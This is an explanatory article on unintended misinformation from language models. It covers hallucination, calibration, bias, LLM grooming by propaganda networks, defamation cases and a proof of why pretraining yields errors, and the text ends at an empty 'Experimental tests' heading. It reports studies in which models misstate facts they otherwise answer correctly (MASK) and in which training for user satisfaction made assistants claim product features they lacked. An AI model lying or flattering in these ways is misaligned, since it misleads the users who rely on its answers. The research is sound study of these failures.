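# Unintended misinformation from language models: hallucination, bias and errors in medicine, law and education

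## What language models do and what counts as a false output

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people now ask them about medicines, court judgments and homework. Some of the answers are unintentionally false. For example, a chatbot may cite a book that does not exist or reverse a document's finding when summarising it. Such output is misinformation, which is false or misleading content produced without intent to deceive, unlike disinformation, which is false content made or spread in order to deceive.

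### How a model produces a sentence

A model works on tokens, which according to *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* are units such as words, word fragments and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could follow. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". To write, the software picks one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This random selection is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens.

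The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that came next in the text receives a higher probability. They do this by minimising the average of −log p(x) over the training texts x, which is larger when the model gives those texts a low probability. The procedure includes no labels for true and false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model receives only positive examples of fluent language.

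Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, illustrate the result with an unfinished sentence about Kalai: "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…". Many sentences in the training text have a date after "was born on", so a pretrained model gives nearly all of its probability to dates. If Kalai's birthday appears nowhere in that text, the model has no basis for preferring the right date, and the probability is spread across the days of the year. Sampling still produces a date, perhaps 3 July. The finished sentence is grammatical and specific but almost certainly wrong, even if every sentence in the training text was true.

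Post-training turns the text-completing model into an assistant. Developers train it first on example answers and then by reward. In the reward stage, people, or a second model trained to match their preferences, score the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. A model can learn at this stage to reply "I don't know", but it can also pick up faults. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, a guide for researchers, names sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, as one product of training on human feedback.

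Post-training does not reliably stop models from inventing birthdays. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to give the date only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

### Closed-book answers, abstention and calibration

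DeepSeek-V3 answered that question closed-book, using only its own parameters, without a web search or supplied documents. Many assistants can now improve on this with retrieval, in which software fetches relevant documents and the model bases its answer on them. A test result therefore means little unless the reader knows which method the model used. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for false output, draws short questions from Wikipedia pages, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia. The model must answer without seeing the page.

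When a question has a single right answer, a model can give it, make an error or abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". Sometimes abstaining is the only good response. Bang and colleagues also ask about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. In their illustration, the failing answer says the shop is well known and praises its unique collections.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* makes the usual comparison with a weather forecaster. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on certain days, it rains on 30% of them. Likewise, about 70% of the statements to which a calibrated model assigns a probability of 70% are true.

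A perfectly calibrated model can still be inaccurate. If a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, it is perfectly calibrated, because each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. But a date sampled from the model will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The reader sees only "3 July", not its probability. The confidence of a model's wording is separate from its internal probabilities, so a model can state an answer without qualification even when it gives that answer a very low probability.

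### Hallucination, factual error and unfaithful output

A hallucination is a plausible, confidently worded output that is false or that the source supplied to the model does not support. Confidently worded means stated without hedging, as in "3 July" rather than "I am not sure, but perhaps in July".

Not all researchers observe that limit. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. The team also surveyed 24 first authors. Of these, 23 thought researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so. One paper's "hallucination rate" may therefore include hedged answers while another's leaves them out.

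The definition covers two kinds of failure, and *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. A factual error contradicts the world. In the first example, a model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature names Haruki Murakami instead of Jon Fosse. An unfaithful output contradicts or adds to the supplied text. In the second example, a news article reports that a company's quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion, below analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion, but the model's summary says the company exceeded expectations. A reader needs outside knowledge to catch the first error but can catch the second by checking the article.

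An output can fail one test and pass the other. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the games took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true but unfaithful to the document, while "Mars" is faithful but false. Similarly, a doctor who asks for a summary of a patient's record wants to know what it contains, including anything unusual. A model that replaces an odd entry with a likelier one has failed at the task even if its guess is right.

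Whether an answer counts as wrong depends on what the evaluator takes as the truth. Liu and colleagues' framework requires the evaluator to specify a reference world (a document, a database or the real world), the part of it available to the model, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In their test case, a passage puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarisation would mark this reply as a hallucination, but someone who studies general question answering would not.

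Many older definitions of hallucination include claims that the source neither supports nor refutes. The framework of Liu and colleagues, which sets out to unify the literature, classes such claims as unknown unless the evaluator stipulates that the source document is complete.

### The labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic"

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles and sorted the hallucinations in them by origin. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material in the article, and extrinsic hallucinations add material that a reader could not infer from it.

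*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. If the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic, because it contradicts the source. If a summary of an article about COVID-19 vaccines states that China has already started clinical trials, and the article never mentions China, the addition is extrinsic, because the source can neither confirm nor refute it. Both labels describe output that is unfaithful to the source, but an extrinsic hallucination may be true. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, one system added the year 2016 to a summary about the London mayoral election. The year was correct, but the article did not give it.

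The scheme assumes a source text, which a chatbot answering closed-book, without supplied material, does not have. Bang and colleagues therefore redefined an intrinsic hallucination as one inconsistent with the input and an extrinsic hallucination as one inconsistent with the training data. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, adopt the new meanings and class anything that the supplied context does not support as intrinsic. They would therefore class the sentence about Chinese trials as intrinsic, whereas Ji and colleagues would class it as extrinsic.

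Other recent work defines these terms in different ways. Kalai and colleagues (2025) use "extrinsic" for outputs that contradict the training data or external reality. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps the older, source-based meanings and adds that factual errors can be of either type. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses "factuality hallucination" for factual error and "faithfulness hallucination" for unfaithful output. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) argues that this division confuses where an error comes from with the standard used to judge it.

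In work since 2025, "extrinsic" tends to mean a factual error and "intrinsic" an unfaithful output. Outdated answers are an exception. Bang and colleagues describe a model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked late in 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo instead of Paris. They do not count this as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. They have reasonable grounds for this, since truth about the world can be hard to establish and the remedies differ. A model can avoid inventing facts by abstaining when uncertain, but correcting an outdated fact requires new information. However, outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, so *HalluLens* has to use Wikipedia as a stand-in. Outdated and invented drug doses are also both factual errors, and equally dangerous to somebody who acts on them.

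Researchers disagree about the word "hallucination". In people it is a false perception, but a language model perceives nothing, so some researchers prefer "confabulation", which *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) describes as a disorder in which patients produce false memories without trying to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) acknowledges that both words are analogies from psychiatry that liken software to a person. Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term and reserve "confabulation" for confident errors that persist however one rewords the question.

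### Bias

Bias is error or unequal treatment that leans systematically in one direction, for example against one group of people. Chua, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models*, trace it to the training data, the model's design or the training process. Because bias is a pattern, it usually takes many outputs to show it, whereas a single sentence is enough to establish a hallucination.

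Falsehood and bias can occur separately. Suppose a model is asked for the birthdays of a thousand obscure people. It returns dates scattered at random over the year, and is wrong as often about women as about men and as often about Nigerians as about Norwegians. Nearly every answer is false, but the errors are not biased.

Suppose that two employees, Anna and Mark, have identical records. Each finished a large project under budget and missed two deadlines. A manager asks a model for a one-sentence assessment of each, and the model writes that Mark finished a large project under budget and that Anna missed two deadlines. Both sentences are true, so a fact-checker going line by line would find no error, but the selection of facts is unfair to Anna.

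Swapping the names and running the request again can expose this bias. If the praise stays with "Mark", it is due to the name. The underlying standard, which Chua and colleagues describe as counterfactual fairness, is that the output for a person should stay the same if only a demographic attribute, such as sex, were different. The result from one pair of assessments could still be due to random sampling, so a reliable test needs hundreds of pairs.

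### From training data to consequence

An unintended falsehood can be traced through six steps: training data, learned behaviour, reward, output, check and consequence. In the birthday case, the training data lack the date, but the model has learned to write one anyway after "was born on". Rewards during post-training can then make the model more likely either to abstain or to guess, and sampling turns the resulting probabilities into an output, "3 July". A web search, a second model or an editor should then check the date. Bias arises through the same steps, but checks on single sentences will mostly miss it. The consequence depends on where the text is used. A wrong birthday in a biographical note is an embarrassment, but in a hospital file it can attach one patient's history to another patient.

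## How unintended falsehood differs from disinformation

Language models and propagandists can both produce false statements, but most writers distinguish the two cases by intent. In *Information disorder*, a report for the Council of Europe, Wardle and Derakhshan (2017) defined misinformation as false content spread without meaning harm, disinformation as false content spread to cause harm, and malinformation as genuine information spread to cause harm.

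Some definitions of disinformation require an intention to harm, while many others require an intention to deceive. The two definitions usually cover the same cases, but a company that invents customer reviews means to deceive its customers and may not wish to harm them.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, applies this distinction to language models. Its "misinformation harms" category covers cases in which a model gives people false or misleading information, while "malicious uses" covers cases in which a person sets out to do harm with a model, for example by running a disinformation campaign more cheaply. The same false sentence can belong to either category, depending on whether anyone intended the falsehood.

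### A definition without intent

Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, defines misinformation more broadly as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whether the cause is ignorance, honest error or deliberate deception. Disinformation is then a subset of misinformation. Fact-checkers can apply this definition without knowing anyone's motives, which is convenient when the source is a machine. However, readers can't tell from the label alone whether anyone intended to deceive them.

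Shao argues that hallucination is a distinct form of misinformation. Research on human misinformation attributes it to cognitive bias, motivated reasoning or attempts to deceive, none of which describes a program that predicts the next token. In February 2025, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers, though Google did not intend to mislead anybody. Shao adds that remedies such as fact-checking often assume that the communicator acts with intent.

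The argument is only partly convincing. People also make honest mistakes, so the lack of intent does not set hallucinations apart, and the evidence against bee-powered computers is the same whoever made the claim. Shao also concludes that hallucination is "different from misinformation", which conflicts with calling it a form of misinformation unless "misinformation" now means only the human kind. Hallucinations also do not always contradict the evidence. For example, the year added to the summary about the London mayoral election was correct.

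A better reason to treat hallucinations separately is how they reach people. Unlike most rumours, a chatbot's falsehood has no author who could retract it. It may appear in only one conversation, where other people can't find it, and the next person to ask may get a different falsehood.

### Lying and bullshit

On the standard philosophical account, a liar says something they believe to be false and wants the listener to believe it. A model that has no information about a person's birthday and answers "3 July" is not lying, because it has no belief that the date is false.

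The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshitting from lying in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter does not care what the truth is. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a visiting politician who says that a town's people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. Bullshit may be true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's explanation that the bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to, but not necessarily the facts.

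In 2024 Hicks, Humphries and Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied the concept of bullshit to ChatGPT. They argued that developers design such systems to produce convincing text, and that accuracy is at best a by-product. They distinguished "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They reasoned that if a chatbot has no intentions, it cannot intend to convey truths, so its output is at least soft bullshit. This applies even when the output is accurate, so the label doesn't help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

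Fisher doubts that a mindless system can be indifferent, if indifference is a state of mind. Even if having no attitude counted as indifference, a bullshitter must first say something, and saying something normally requires intentions. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", but it is not telling anyone to be quiet. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further, arguing that model outputs have no literal meaning because models cannot plausibly have the intentions that meaning requires. They accept that people can still acquire true beliefs from these outputs. People can presumably acquire false beliefs in the same way, so the outputs could misinform them even if the argument is sound.

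To avoid this difficulty, Fisher redefines bullshitting for machines as answering a factual question with a claim the system has not first assessed for truth. Under this definition, a developer can prevent bullshitting by adding a check. In October 2023, ChatGPT answered one of Fisher's prompts with a detailed story about John Major, the former British prime minister, falling into a pond. In November, it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of the incident. Fisher suspected that OpenAI had added a check. Two sampled answers cannot show this, but Fisher's argument depends only on such a check being possible.

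*Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025) rejects the comparison with Frankfurt altogether. *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025) explains that a bullshitter has an ulterior motive, whereas an actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to its truth but isn't bullshitting. A model can also track truth indirectly, much as a compass follows a magnetic field and so helps a walker find north. For example, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true.

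A language model's claims about Shakespeare tend to follow the truth because its training text about him is plentiful and mostly right. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the model has no information to guide its answer. It therefore makes more sense to ask how closely a model's claims follow the truth on a given kind of question than whether all its output is bullshit.

### Measuring indifference to truth

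Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, proposed a measure called the Bullshit Index. For each of many statements they record p, the probability that the model gives to the statement being true when they put it as a multiple-choice question. They treat p as the model's belief. They also record y, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement to a user and 0 if it denies it. The index depends on the correlation r between the two:

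BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average of p over the statements the model asserts, μ₀ is the average over those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements it asserts.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it asserts the two likely statements and denies the others, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts one likely and one unlikely statement, r is 0 and the index is 1, because its claims are unrelated to its probabilities. If it asserts only the two unlikely statements, r is −1 and the index is again 0. Liang and colleagues regard this pattern as lying, since a liar's claims also depend on what the liar believes.

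The researchers tested two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, as shopping assistants, comparing each model before and after further training to satisfy users. In each scenario, the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had a record that left this unclear. When the record was unclear, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% after. When the record showed that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The index rose by 0.285. The researchers concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth about the products, but not much more confused about them.

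This is good evidence that reward training can weaken the link between a model's probabilities and its claims. It does not show how often this happens in current commercial assistants, because the models were small and the training rewarded immediate satisfaction. A high index also does not require anything like an agenda, since a model that answers yes to nearly everything will score close to 1.

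The team also counted rhetorical forms of bullshit, including paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. These counts are weaker evidence because agreement among human raters was only 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Propaganda that chatbots repeat

A model can also repeat falsehoods that a deceiver planted, without its developer intending it to. The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of pieces of propaganda online. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) concludes that the network almost certainly aims to influence language models, a tactic that some researchers call "LLM grooming". Researchers at DFRLab found the network's content in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers use for pretraining, and saw signs that models had absorbed it. Lawfare describes a less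 direct route, in which false narratives from a Russian operation known as Storm-1516 pass through so many websites that they eventually appear in search results.

Estimates of how often chatbots repeat such claims vary widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers to relevant questions. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) cites a later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that put 13 prompts to four chatbots and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites.

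The results from 2026 are just as far apart:

- The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models, as InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports. About one in six supported or amplified claims from a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions, and 52% rebutted them.
- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of the relevant answers, of which there were 128 for each model.
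- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, report that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. When the models do give the Kremlin's perspective, they question it more than half the time.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of questions. GDI studied "data voids", topics with little or no mainstream coverage, where a search may return mainly the propagandists' own pages. Greene and Shapiro asked about narratives the Kremlin is pushing and about Ukraine in general, and found even less propaganda in answers to the general questions. They criticise earlier studies for relying on a few models and questions. Their result is the better guide to answers to ordinary questions about the war, but it does not contradict the finding that obscure topics are much riskier.

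In these cases the original claim is disinformation, because its author set out to deceive, but the model's repetition of it is unintended. The model may even have summarised its source accurately. Developers can act against the source of such a falsehood, and GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites to exclude. Such a list would not stop a model from inventing a birthday, because that error does not come from a site.

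### Models that contradict their own answers

Some false statements look more like lies, because the same model gives the correct answer in other circumstances. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test to separate such cases from ignorance. They call a model accurate if its belief matches the facts, and honest if its statement matches its belief. Whether a model has beliefs in the human sense is open to dispute, so they substitute the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive.

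Each of the 1,500 test items concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The model first receives a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the fact. The researchers then ask about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. A second model extracts the answers, and a program compares them. With some invented figures, the possible results look like this:

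| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4% every time | 11.4% | Accurate and honest |
| 11.4% every time | 4% | Accurate but lying |
| 9% every time | 9% | Inaccurate but honest |
| A different figure each time | 4% | No belief, so not a lie |

The last row describes many hallucinations. DeepSeek-V3, with its three different birthdays for Kalai, had no consistent answer to betray.

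Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the items, DeepSeek-V3 on 53.5%, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. These rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. However, the study also found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87 on a scale from −1 to 1) but less honest (−0.60). A high score on a factual test is therefore no evidence that a model will answer honestly when a prompt discourages it.

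The test still cannot establish that a model is lying, because Ren and colleagues wrote the intention to mislead into the scenarios and did not test for it separately. Some scenarios have the model misinform the user directly. In others, the user wants text that will deceive a wider audience, so the clearest intention to deceive is the user's, and the result is disinformation that a person has made with a model's help.

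### Falsehoods that users pass on

Suppose a reader believes the AI Overview about microscopic bees and sends it to friends. The writer of the original story was joking, Google was trying to answer a search, and the reader was sharing something interesting. The friends may believe something false, although nobody tried to deceive them. If the reader learns the story is false and still posts it to frighten people away from a computer brand, the same story becomes disinformation.

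People who repeat a chatbot's false answer in good faith can still be at fault for not checking it. Some professionals, such as lawyers who cite cases in court, have a duty to verify what they submit. A person who pastes a chatbot's answer into an essay without caring whether it is true fits Frankfurt's description of a bullshitter better than the chatbot does.

### What safeguards can catch

Many defences against disinformation look for signs of bad intent. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as one for fifty fake eyewitness accounts of an atrocity. Investigators trace campaigns through linked accounts and websites. For example, OpenAI blocked accounts connected to the Rybar network. According to InternetUA, the network had used ChatGPT to create content for Russian influence campaigns.

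These defences have nothing to detect when a nurse asks a chatbot for the maximum dose of a drug, because the question is legitimate and the account is genuine. Only checking the answer itself will reveal an error.

### Fault in law

When false output causes harm, courts look at the conduct of the company or person behind the software, and some legal claims do not require intent to mislead. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could claim the discount after buying a ticket, which contradicted the airline's policy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a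 separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Shao lists the case among the consequences of hallucination, although the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT. The chatbot may not have used a large language model, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to one that did.

American defamation law is more demanding. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had quickly established that the accusation was false, so the court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken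 it as fact. It also found that OpenAI had shown neither negligence nor actual malice, and that Walters could not recover damages.

Later claimants have got further. In July 2026 Google lost its bid to end a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements from its AI tools (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's unusual theory of actual malice, in which a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker". A chatbot's statements about its developer's motives are weak evidence on their own, because it can invent them as easily as it invents statements about an activist.

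James Keene, an author and television producer, has a more conventional way to show fault. He alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that did not contain the claim. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his amended complaint, filed in October, accuses Google of continuing to publish false claims long after he told the company about them. If he can prove this, Google will find it harder to call the later statements innocent errors. Neither his allegations nor Starbuck's have gone to trial.

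A Munich court has held Google liable for AI Overviews that falsely linked two local publishers to scams, according to So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. Google is challenging the decision, which is likely to affect other AI platforms, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

Defamation law protects only people and organisations whose reputations suffer, so somebody who acts on a wrong drug dose must rely on other kinds of claim. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes one such claim. The pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

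Many errors are too small or too scattered to lead to a lawsuit. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell address these in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), using the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident output that contains factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They argue that many subtle errors can together gradually degrade shared knowledge, even if no single one injures anybody. Existing European law contains only limited duties of truthfulness, mostly in particular sectors, so they propose a duty on providers to reduce careless speech and to bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes.

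An advantage of the proposal is that nobody would need to prove intent to deceive. Its main difficulty is settling what counts as true on disputed questions and who decides. A regulator would also need to know how much error a careful provider could avoid, which depends on why models produce false statements.

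## Why pretraining produces false statements even from true data

Models repeat some of the errors in their training text. But a pretrained model would still state falsehoods even if developers removed every error, as Kalai and colleagues argued in a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. In their proof, they compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. If a model's probabilities don't separate true statements from false ones, the model will write some of the false ones.

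A language model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by only reciting passages from an error-free training set. Either model would fail at the task of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of text in general, including text the model has not seen. A model that matched those probabilities perfectly would also make no errors, but it would need a prohibitively large training set.

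### The "Is-It-Valid" task

The proof starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts V and errors E. For hallucination, E contains the texts with at least one falsehood. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each set. For any text x, p(x) is its probability in the source of the training data, and p̂(x) is its probability under the model. Kalai and colleagues assume that the source is free of errors, so p(x) = 0 for every x in E.

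"Why Language Models Hallucinate" defines a task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier must label each item as valid or as an error. Half of the items come from the training source, and the other half are errors picked at random with equal probability. Random guessing would get about half of the labels wrong.

Any language model can serve as the classifier. It labels a text valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E| and an error otherwise. The cutoff, 1/|E|, is the probability each error would have if the model wrote nothing but errors and wrote them all equally often. The misclassification rate is the share of items that this rule labels wrongly, and the theorem connects it to the model's own writing:

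error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a text sampled from the model is an error. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, δ, is the absolute difference between the model's probability and the training source's probability for T, the set of texts above the cutoff: δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|.

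The proof treats the texts above and below the cutoff separately. Above it, the misclassified texts are errors. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the items in the task, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice that share.

The misclassified texts below the cutoff are valid. If they make up a share m of the training source, and so m/2 of the items, the model must place at least m − δ of its probability below the cutoff. There are at most |V| valid texts there, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. They therefore have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the probability below the cutoff goes to errors.

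For example, suppose the source gives the birthdays of 100 people, all equally often. A model has learned 50 of them and has no information about the others. It gives each known birthday a probability of 1/100 and spreads the remaining half of its probability evenly over all 365 dates for the other 50 people, which comes to 1/36,500 per statement. There are 36,400 possible errors, so the cutoff is 1/36,400. The classifier accepts the 50 known birthdays and rejects everything else, including the other 50 true birthdays, which are a quarter of the items. The bound is 2 × 0.25 − 100/36,400 − 0, or 49.7%. The model's actual error rate is slightly higher, at 49.9%.

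### Why δ is small after pretraining

In this example δ is zero, because the model and the source both have half of their probability above the cutoff. The model could avoid all errors by writing only the 50 birthdays it knows. All of its probability would then be above the cutoff, δ would be 0.5, and the bound would fall below zero. The theorem therefore allows a model that never errs, but such a model must have a large δ on facts it can't classify.

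Pretraining tends to remove a large δ because it minimises the loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over text from the source. Suppose a developer multiplies the probability of every text above the cutoff by a factor s, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss at s = 1 has size δ. If δ is not zero, a slightly larger or smaller s would lower the loss, so training can easily improve the model further. The model that writes only the birthdays it knows is an extreme case, because it gives half of the true statements a probability of zero, which makes its loss infinite.

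This reasoning assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training finds it. As evidence that real models come close to meeting these conditions, Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so. The measurements concern a choice between the letters A to D, so they are only indirect evidence that δ is small for whole statements.

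A small δ is only a weak form of calibration, since even a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem either. The theorem already covers training text with many abstentions. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as the writers of that text, but their gaps in knowledge differ from the model's. A town clerk who knows everybody's birthday has no reason to write "I don't know", and a model trained without the clerk's records will still imitate the clerk's confidence.

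### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how many errors to expect, Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of options and independently of the answers to other questions. Birthdays nearly fit this description, because knowing the birthdays of a person's neighbours does not help anyone work out that person's birthday.

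Nobody can directly count the facts missing from the training data, but a method Alan Turing devised can estimate their share from the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the catch. Turing's method estimates a 20 in 100 chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species. In the same way, the singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N.

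The proof by Kalai and colleagues relies on the fact that the answer to an unseen question has no influence on training. One can therefore imagine drawing the answer after training has finished, when the classifier's labels are already fixed. On average, the classifier can do no better on such questions than a coin toss. Twice its misclassification rate is then at least about the share of unseen questions, which sr estimates. With a probability of at least 99%,

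error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E꜀| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E꜀| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. The 2 is the number of valid responses to each question, the correct answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for chance differences between the training sample and its source, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million examples about birthdays and the singleton rate is 20%. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 2/364, or 0.55%. The third term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 1.46%. Subtracting both from 20% shows that the error rate must be at least about 18% minus δ.

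With only 1,000 examples, the third term would be 242%, making the bound negative and therefore no constraint. At this singleton rate, the bound is positive only with roughly 330,000 examples or more. The common summary, that a singleton rate of 20% means hallucinating on at least 20% of birthdays, omits these corrections.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly as high as it could be. They describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer in the training data. On unseen questions, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks an option at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1%, so the lowest possible error rate when δ is zero lies between 18% and 20.1%.

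These percentages apply when questions come up as often as they do in the training source, so celebrities count for more than people with a single obituary. The errors need not involve the singletons, because a model can memorise a date that appears only once in its training data. In the algorithm just described, all the errors are about people whose birthdays don't appear there at all.

The singleton bound is uninformative for many other facts. Countries' capitals, for example, appear so often in training text that their singleton rate is close to zero, and models seldom get them wrong. Invented references are harder to explain. Kalai and colleagues expect books and articles to have a low singleton rate, since CVs, web pages and other publications mention them, yet models have often made up references. The researchers suggest that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network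 stores titles less reliably than a database would.

The bound also doesn't apply directly to facts that a model can partly infer. For example, a person's name often gives a clue to their first language, so a model can guess that language better than chance even for someone who never appears in its data.

### Experimental tests

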